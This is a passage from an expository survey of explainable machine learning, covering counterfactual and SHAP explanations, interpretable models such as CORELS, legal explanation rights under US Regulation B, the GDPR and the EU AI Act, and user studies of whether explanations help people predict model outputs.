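A counterfactual also describes the model at only one other point. A nonlinear model might approve the loan at a balance of $30,000 but reject it at $40,000. The counterfactual also applies only to the model as it stood, so if the lender raises its threshold to 230,000, a balance of $30,000 is no longer enough. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 50 technical papers and found that most methods identify a profile that would have got the loan, without working out which actions would produce that profile.

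The provider of an explanation chooses which true counterfactuals to present, and may have its own interests. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine a platform where advertisers bid to appear beside explanations. They warn that a provider could add unnecessary features to an explanation to attract advertisers.

### Why a large attribution need not change the decision

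A feature can contribute a great deal to a score and have no effect on the decision the lender bases on it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct an example with three yes-or-no features. The score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

and the system approves any case that scores at least 1. When all three features equal 1, the score is 22. Against a baseline of zeros, SHAP gives 6 to A₁, 6 to A₂ and 10 to A₃. But removing A₃ still leaves a score of 2, which is an approval. A₃ adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough for approval without it. The feature with the largest attribution can therefore never change the decision.

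An analyst can apply SHAP to the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The attributions are then ½, ½ and 0, which correctly shows that A₃ doesn't matter. A system whose score is A₁A₂ has the same attributions, but it refuses if either A₁ or A₂ is removed, while the first system refuses only if both are. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a third system with the same attributions in which removing A₃ alone flips the decision. A₃'s attribution is still zero because its positive contributions in some orderings of the features cancel its negative contributions in others.

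Their alternative, a version of the counterfactual explanation, is a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are set to reference values, such as the population average. No smaller set within it would change the decision. They tested it on 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, with a simulated lender that refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first in all four refusals they examined. One of these refusals had six counterfactual explanations and another had fifteen, but they shared only one, that the loan amount was too large.

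These explanations, like SHAP's, depend on a baseline. When the researchers replaced the population averages with the values expected for similar approved applicants, the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations for any of the four cases, and low income became a sufficient explanation for each.

### Similar cases

Some models compare cases directly. A nearest-neighbour model finds the k past cases most similar to the new one and returns their average result. If k is 5 and two of the five most similar borrowers repaid, the model returns 0.4. Showing the applicant those five borrowers is a faithful explanation, because the model used nothing else. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this to how doctors and lawyers check a decision against earlier cases.

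This explanation shows whether past borrowers repaid, so it contains some evidence about outcomes, which attributions and counterfactuals lack. It helps users judge whether the output is right. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the applicant changed something, because borrowers who had $30,000 in the bank may have differed from her in other ways.

With other kinds of model, similar cases are a post hoc explanation and can mislead. Suppose the lender using the formula shows the applicant the past case closest to hers in dollars. It belongs to someone with a salary of $76,000 and a balance of $32,000, who is $8,000 away and got the loan with a score of 236,000. Someone else, with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $25,000, is $15,000 away and was refused, as she was, with a score of 215,000. Distance in dollars doesn't reflect the different weights the formula gives salary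 and balance.

Prototypes are a small set of typical cases that an algorithm selects to represent the rest, such as four profiles of borrowers who usually default. They summarize the data quickly, but they don't show how the model treats someone who falls between two of them.

A training case is influential if leaving it out would change the model. The influence of case i on the output for x is f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x), where f is the model trained on all the cases and f₋ᵢ is the model trained without case i. Retraining a large model once for every case takes too much computation, so analysts usually approximate this difference. A developer can use it to trace a strange output to a mislabelled record. The difference doesn't show which features mattered, and the influential case may look nothing like the case being explained.

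### Rules that suffice for an output

A counterfactual gives a change that would be enough to alter the output, whereas a rule explanation gives facts that are enough to keep the output the same. For the refused applicant, one such rule is "salary of at most $90,000 and balance of at most $26,000". Applicants covered by this rule can score at most 90,000 + 5 × 26,000 = 220,000, so the lender refuses them all.

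For complicated models a rule without exceptions is usually too much to ask. An anchor is a rule A that covers the case x and keeps the output the same with high probability:

P( f(z) = f(x) given that z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

The analyst sets τ, often at 95%, and draws the test cases z from some population or from altered copies of x. Among the rules that pass, she prefers those that cover many cases. Whether a rule passes also depends on the choice of population. "Balance of at most $25,000" qualifies as an anchor at τ = 95% if only 4% of such applicants earn enough to get the loan anyway, but the same rule could fail at a branch with higher-earning customers.

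An anchor doesn't predict the outcome for anyone it doesn't cover. An applicant with a salary of $95,000 and a balance of $20,000 falls outside the first rule and is still refused, with a score of 195,000. Wachter and colleagues make this point about MYCIN, an early medical expert system. Under one of its rules, being gram-negative and coccus-shaped was strong evidence that an organism was *Neisseria*, but the system could also identify a sample that didn't fit the rule as *Neisseria*.

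### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read in full instead of summarizing black boxes. Her main reason is that the summaries are not fully faithful to the black box. An explanation that matched it perfectly would itself be an interpretable model and could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones.

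An explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still be unfaithful to how the model works. In American data on reoffending, race is correlated with age and criminal history. If a model uses only age and criminal history, a simple imitation of it might therefore predict an arrest "because" a defendant is Black. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

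Black boxes also make it harder to use other information and to catch mistakes. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and a judge who can't see inside it may not know that. COMPAS also requires more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

Rudin's alternative, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, is short enough to state in full. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is

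- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise predict no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the best list includes an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in general, but on the Broward data CORELS found it and proved that it was the best in under a minute.

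Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies find it hard to profit from a model anyone can copy.

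### Is there a cost in accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, takes the opposing view that simple models are often less accurate, particularly on complex tasks. Much of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. A straight line in age is a poor description of most risks. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds them up:

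f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

A person can read each curve in a generalized additive model (GAM) separately. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

More recent work mostly finds that interpretable models lose a little accuracy, by an amount that depends on the data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), a systematic review, found that neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, but that their lead had narrowed over time. It describes the loss of accuracy from using a generalised additive model as modest for many tabular problems. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced an interpretable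 neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched the black-box models on two. This result is encouraging for interpretable models in general, but it also means that the older ones were less accurate than an interpretable model could be.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Two methods consistently did better than the rest at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no problems such as loan approval, no ranking was stable, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little indication of which method would do best. The study didn't include black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models instead. It does suggest that an organization complying with either of Rudin's proposals would have to try several interpretable methods,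 since a poor result from one is little evidence of how the others would perform.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, offers a theory of when a simple model should lose little accuracy. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same dataset with nearly the same error, and he named this the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small ε of the lowest error. Rudin argues that noisy outcomes enlarge this set. Noise makes complicated models generalize badly, which leads analysts to use simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the candidates are about equally good. A large enough set of good models is likely to include a simple one, provided that simple models can approximate complicated ones well.

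Loan repayment is noisy in this sense, because two people with identical records can turn out differently. Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scoring models at Fair Isaac and replied to Breiman's paper. On the same data, his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Images and language are different, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate on such problems. Her theory therefore supports her proposals for lending and criminal justice much better than those for reading tissue slides.

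### Readability and the many good models

Interpretable models aren't always easy to read. A decision tree with 200 conditions is interpretable in form, but nobody can hold it in mind. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) points out that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify, and Billa and colleagues resorted to proxies such as the size of a tree. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems in which interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. Rudin replies that interpretability depends on the field and that the model's makers should design for it. That is reasonable, but it makes interpretability harder for a regulator to check than accuracy.

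The Rashomon effect also limits what an interpretable model can reveal. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, notes that equally good models can differ dramatically in which features they rely on and in their predictions for individuals. A refused applicant may be shown a short, entirely faithful rule list when another, equally accurate list would have given her the loan. The list she sees explains the lender's decision but not why the lender chose that list. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) raises the same problem for learning about the world from a model, since it is unclear which model to interpret when many fit well.

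Rudin doesn't claim that interpretable models reveal causes. She writes that past crimes help predict future ones but don't cause them. A 30-year-old with three prior offences can see from the CORELS list that a fourth would change the output to "arrest", but not whether a job or a move to another town would make an arrest less likely.

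## What applicants, professionals and developers are given

Analysts can explain one model in many ways, but nobody receives every explanation. The ones a person sees depend on their role, what the software's makers chose to display, and sometimes the law.

### Six kinds of question

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni and Zarei, 2018) sorts explanations into six types by the question they answer, and also groups them by who asks it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, lists the same six types. Someone who has the lender's formula, salary + 5 × bank balance with a threshold of 225,000, can answer all six questions.

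| Type | The refused applicant's question | Answer from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the lender score people? | Salary plus five times the balance; 225,000 is enough |
| Why | Why did I get this score? | 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000 |
| Why not | Why didn't I get the loan? | The score was 25,000 short |
| What if | What if I earned $85,000? | The score would be 210,000, still a refusal |
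| How to | What would have got me the loan? | A balance of $30,000 at the same salary |
| What else | Who else got this answer? | Someone with a $90,000 salary and a $25,000 balance |

Anyone with the formula can answer all six questions without knowing whether any borrower repaid. The answers therefore don't show whether the refusal was right or what will happen if the applicant acts. But "how to" sounds like a prediction, so an applicant who learns that $30,000 would have been enough may take it as a promise.

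### Who sees what

Dhar and colleagues divide the recipients of explanations into four groups by what they know and what they want. Developers know the model well but know little about the field where it is used, and they want to improve the model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know the field but not the model, and have decisions to make. Validators, such as auditors, know a moderate amount about both and check for fairness and compliance. Subjects, the patients and customers affected by the decisions, usually know little about either and want to understand or contest the outcome.

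Dhar and colleagues then match methods to groups. They consider counterfactuals suitable for subjects, operators and validators; surrogate methods such as SHAP and LIME for developers and validators; and circuit tracing for developers only. These are design recommendations, and real displays often don't follow them.

American lenders commonly give a refused applicant a short list of reasons. The federal sample notice has boxes for the lender to tick, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The list addresses why the applicant was refused but gives no figure for the income that would have been sufficient, so it resembles an attribution more than a counterfactual.

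Professionals may get even less. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have to decide which calls about suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which displays a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years. The score is a forecast, but it doesn't answer the fourth question, because a high score doesn't show that investigating would make the child safer.

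Dhar and colleagues imagine a system that detects early signs of a disease, and ask whether its explanation should show a doctor the features behind the output or the system's rate of false positives. The features help the doctor see why the model flagged a particular patient, and the false positive rate helps her judge whether the flag is right, although it is an average over many patients.

Developers have the most detailed displays. The SHAP software draws a "waterfall" chart that starts at the average output, labelled E[f(X)], adds a coloured bar for each feature and ends at the output for the case, labelled f(x). If the lender's average applicant earns $90,000 and has $30,000 in the bank, the refused applicant's chart runs from 240,000 down to 200,000. The chart addresses the first question and, unlike the tick-box notice, shows the baseline. A developer can also answer the second question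 by running the model on any case, and the third, at least for past borrowers, by looking up whether they repaid. An outside auditor can do these things only if the lender grants access to the model and the records.

Users of chatbots mostly see a general warning. ChatGPT, for example, has displayed "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning is the same under every answer, so it can't help a user tell a right answer from a wrong one. Users can also ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but its fluent reply may not reflect how it produced that answer. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act require that people be told they are dealing with a machine, but don't require reasons for what the chatbot writes. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

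Zhang and colleagues report that most explanations are still static, meaning users can read them but not change anything. A static display can show what would happen only in the cases its designer thought of. Where designers offer interaction, one of the most common functions is simulation, in which the user changes an input and sees the new output. If a lender put a simulation on its website, an applicant could try a salary of $85,000 without seeing the formula.

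### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles American applicants to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender may not simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. These rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

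Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, even if the applicant will find their connection to her creditworthiness puzzling. The commentary thus explicitly ranks faithfulness above plausibility. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence", for instance, without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

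For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways to pick the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The comparison group is a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects the reasons in the same way as it affects SHAP values.

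Suppose again that the average applicant earns $90,000 and has $30,000 in the bank. The refused applicant is 25,000 points below average on her balance and 15,000 below on her salary, so her notice lists both. The notice could instead compare her with applicants who only just pass. Suppose they earn $60,000 on average and have $35,000 in the bank. She is 50,000 points behind them on balance but 15,000 ahead on salary, so this notice lists only her balance. Both notices are lawful and true of the formula.

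The first notice could easily mislead her about what to change, because it doesn't distinguish between her salary and her balance. Raising her salary to the average of $90,000 would have given a score of 215,000, and she would still have been refused. Raising her balance to the average of $30,000 would have got her the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' point that a feature with a large attribution need not change the decision therefore also applies to lists of reasons.

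When Congress extended the Act in 1976, the responsible Senate committee hoped that refused applicants would learn where their credit was deficient. But the resulting duty covers only the reasons for a past decision, the "adverse action taken". Lenders need not say what would get the next application approved or whether the applicant could repay.

Regulation B addresses future consequences in one situation, when an application is incomplete. The lender may then send a notice that lists the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will not consider the application further without a reply. The applicant then knows what to do and what will happen if she doesn't. But the warning covers only the lender's own procedure, which the lender controls, and not the credit decision or repayment.

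### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result.

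The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the company had assessed her, it gave her a score indicating very good credit standing and wrote that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, there were clear signs that this information was incorrect, because the profile the operator had acted on showed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

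So CK had received an explanation, but apparently of a different output from the one that lost her the contract. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the actual profile came about. The judgment repeatedly refers to the "procedure and principles actually applied". Under it, as under the American commentary, an explanation must be faithful and not just plausible.

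An expert whom the Vienna court appointed had wanted CK to receive much more. His list included

- the data about her that went into each factor,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value she received for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

He also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate. With all this information, she could have computed her score under any change, much as the loan applicant can.

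The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The lender's formula has only two terms, so it might well meet that standard. For a model like Dun & Bradstreet's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, "a balance of $30,000 would have been enough" would qualify.

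The verb form limits such a statement to the model as it stood, as with any counterfactual explanation, so the company can comply without committing itself to any future decision. According to the court, CK needs to understand the decision so that she can express her point of view and contest it. The court does not list getting a better result next time as a purpose of the explanation.

Only the words "envisaged consequences" could require more. They refer to the consequences of the processing for the person, such as losing the chance of a contract because of a low score. The CJEU noted that the Vienna court had not asked about them. The guidelines the CJEU relied on, which European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, are not binding law. They illustrate the words with a motor insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how people drive. The insurer explains that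 dangerous driving may mean higher premiums and offers tips on driving better to reduce them. This advice concerns a future output, the premium, and the insurer doesn't have to forecast whether a customer who follows the tips will have fewer accidents.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets prevented it from disclosing more. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore be able to test whether an explanation is faithful even when the person who received it can't.

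The GDPR's provisions on explanations were still unchanged in December 2026. The European Commission had proposed amending the regulation in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position. On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes as planned. The digital rights network EDRi had objected to a proposal to weaken Article 22, the GDPR's main safeguard on automated decisions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text among the member states no longer contained that proposal.

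### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right doesn't apply if a bank employee reads the score and then genuinely decides for herself, because the decision isn't solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so its right can still apply when a human makes the decision. It covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

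The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role could help someone who doesn't know whether her refusal came from the employee or the score. Of the three duties, this one is the most clearly limited to the past, because it doesn't require the bank to state what would have changed the result and the article has no equivalent of the GDPR's "envisaged consequences".

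Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. An applicant refused solely because of the score must therefore rely on the GDPR. An opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the older one.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act, postponing the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the general date of August 2026 still applies to provisions without a date of their own. Article 86 is one of these, since the amending regulation neither changes it nor lists it among the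 postponed articles.

The right has formally applied since August. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A bank could therefore argue that no system will count as high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists.

Article 111, also amended, may matter more. Under it, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, this means a bank that installs its scoring model in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged owes no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

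### What people receive and what they ask for

An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information, and the ruling became final. The company provided nothing further, and the city authority in charge of enforcement found its original reply adequate. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling, in a dispute over a €10 contract. CK's case shows that a person exercising the right may need two rounds of litigation to find out that a reply doesn't match the decision, though one case can't show how often companies give wrong or empty replies.

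People also use these rights for purposes other than understanding a model. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to the page hosting Turki's article. A driver disputing pay or dismissal needs a record of what the company did, so an explanation limited to past decisions is enough.

BEUC, a federation of more than 40 national consumer groups, asks for much the same in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations under Article 86 to cover the system's purpose, the personal data and other inputs, how the organisation used them and how it reached the result. It also wants organisations to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. BEUC says people should be able to tell from an explanation if a company used biased data, failed to validate its system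 or left out human oversight.

Those last items go beyond the reasons for one output. Knowing whether a company validated its system helps people judge whether its outputs are right, which a list of reasons or a counterfactual cannot show. Participants in the study by Schmude and colleagues often asked about reliability too.

BEUC calls for explanations to be "actionable", by which it mostly means that consumers can use them to take legal action. Its paper describes a process in which a consumer requests an explanation, then complains to a regulator if it suggests a breach. Researchers often use "actionable" for advice on getting a better decision, but in the paper BEUC doesn't ask organisations to give such advice, or to forecast what would happen if people followed it.

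That emphasis comes from a policy paper by an organisation that represents consumers in disputes, so it is weak evidence of what individual applicants want. Some professionals want information that none of the three laws would require anyone to provide. In the interviews by Mansi and colleagues, for example, a doctor asked for drug costs. The doctor would have to get the price from a pharmacy and ask the patient what she can afford.

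## Whether explanations help people predict a model's output

People may want to use an explanation of one output to predict what the model would return for another case. Researchers can test how accurate these predictions are by comparing them with the model's actual outputs.

### Simulatability and simulation gain

A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. If h(x) is the person's guess and f(x) is the model's output, the measure is the share of test cases on which they agree:

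simulatability = P( h(x) = f(x) )

A prediction of a model's output is correct if it matches that output, even when the output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird-identification model, notes that a participant can name the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two ways to test people. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and says what would have to change to get a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) replaced the second task with one that is easier to run on many people, in which the experimenters alter the input and ask the person to predict the new output.

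Suppose the refused loan applicant learns only that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough. She would have to guess in a counterfactual simulation test that had her predict what the lender's model would return if she earned $85,000. She would also have to guess in a forward simulation test that had her predict the model's output for a stranger with a salary of $60,000 and a balance of $35,000.

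A high score doesn't show that an explanation helped. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants, someone who always guesses "refused" will be right 80% of the time without reading anything. Researchers therefore need to know how well people do without the explanation, and the difference is the simulation gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same subtraction but replaces the person with a trained model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the before-and-after comparison to language models' explanations of their own behavior.

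An explanation can also reveal the output that people are being asked to predict. The LIME explanations in Hase and Bansal's study included the model's predicted output, so a person who saw one for a test case could read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for some cases and tested them on others.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, prototypes, a "decision boundary" explanation that edits the input step by step until the output flips, or a composite of all four.

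In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered inputs, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them. The model was wrong on half of the original cases, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answers.

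The table shows the gains in percentage points. Each dataset column combines both tests, and each test column combines both datasets.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

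Only LIME's gain on the income data and the prototypes' gain in the counterfactual test are statistically distinguishable from zero. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The margins of error range from 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In one failure, the model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor for that output contained only the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence used "teary" instead, so the anchor didn't apply to it. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this case were correct.

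### Where heatmaps help

Hase and Bansal's students always made their first predictions without explanations and their second with them, so some of any gain could come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by giving different explanations to different people. They recruited 1,150 participants online, about 30 for each condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The explanations were heatmaps over the images, shown only while participants studied.

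The experiment used three tasks, each with its own model. The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly in the last round, for three of the six methods tested. The irrelevant heatmap highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the model.

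| Heatmap during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Irrelevant | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect an output, gave a 21-point gain on huskies and wolves. On leaves, people shown Grad-CAM did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. No method helped with the foxes.

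Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. Someone who sees the snow highlighted can guess the rule, but someone who sees a fox's ear highlighted doesn't know whether its shape, size or colour mattered, and the two kinds of fox have similar ears. This is supported by their finding that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. Common measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help.

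### Counterfactual and causal wording

Lenders and other organisations can often give the same reason as either a causal or a counterfactual explanation. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) compared the two in four experiments. They report 731 participants in their abstract, but the groups described in the paper add up to 720.

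In the first experiment, people studied 16 outputs from an app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit to drive. Half received counterfactual explanations (Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more), and the others received causal ones (she was under the limit because she drank little). Other participants used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. It had the same logic and numbers but unfamiliar labels, such as "PNEC rating".

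People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones, but those who received them were not detectably better at predicting the app's outputs for 16 new cases. Participants were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiments had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether either kind improved people's predictions.

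The second experiment asked people whether they would be willing to drive, or to handle the chemical. Their choices matched the app's output more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, but counterfactual explanations did better on only eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations on six. Matching the app's output is different from predicting it, since someone may expect the app to report that she can drive and still decide to walk. The other two experiments repeated both tasks with an app that was always wrong, and neither type of explanation had an advantage.

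### Felt and actual predictability

Celar and Byrne asked whether explanations were helpful. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, wanted to know whether people feel able to predict a system, and developed a questionnaire to measure it. They began with 60 candidate statements and cut them to six after reviews by experts, interviews and a trial. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. The statements say that

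- the system behaves predictably,
- the person can tell which responses it is likely to give,
- she has seen enough responses to predict its behaviour,
- she knows from past responses what it will probably do,
- she can tell the reasons for its decisions, and
- its behaviour follows a consistent pattern.

The middle pair concerns how much of the system's behaviour a person has seen, and the last pair how random that behaviour seems. These can vary independently, since someone who knows everything about a die still can't predict the next roll. But answers to all six statements were so strongly correlated that Schuff and colleagues recommend using their average as a single score.

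Their first study, with 200 people, tested the questionnaire on an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Each person saw one of five versions, which differed in the number of examples and in how consistently the system treated the same shape. Scores differed between the versions broadly as intended, but the difference was statistically significant for only six of the ten pairs of versions.

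The second study, also with 200 people, used a working program that detects whether a sentence expresses a positive mood. The program adds up the scores of the words and returns "positive" if the total is above zero. It mishandles contractions, so it labeled "Wasn't good..." positive. The program's output depends only on the word scores, so an explanation that shows their sizes is faithful.

Participants studied 20 of the program's outputs, half of them wrong, and then predicted its outputs for new sentences. Six groups of 25 used the normal program. Two of these groups saw heatmaps over the words, two saw bar charts of the same values, and two saw no explanation. One group in each pair also had a box for trying their own sentences. Two more groups saw no explanations and used versions of the program that added random noise to the word scores.

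The program felt more predictable to people with heatmaps than with bar charts, although both displayed the same information. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how many outputs people predicted correctly. Noise significantly reduced correct predictions but did not change how predictable the program felt.

People inevitably predict a random system less accurately. If it returns "positive" for a sentence 70% of the time, nobody can predict that output correctly more than 70% of the time. But people apparently didn't notice that they were doing worse. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants could judge the mood of each sentence themselves and mistook this for knowledge of the program. They had no similar judgment to rely on with the coloured shapes.

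The study supports only a narrow conclusion about explanations. Without the box, people also felt the model was less predictable with bar charts than with no explanation, so the difference between heatmaps and bar charts could come from bar charts lowering that feeling as easily as from heatmaps raising it. Groups of 25 are also too small to rule out modest effects on accuracy. Because the noisy groups had no explanations, the study can't show whether an explanation would have alerted people to the randomness.

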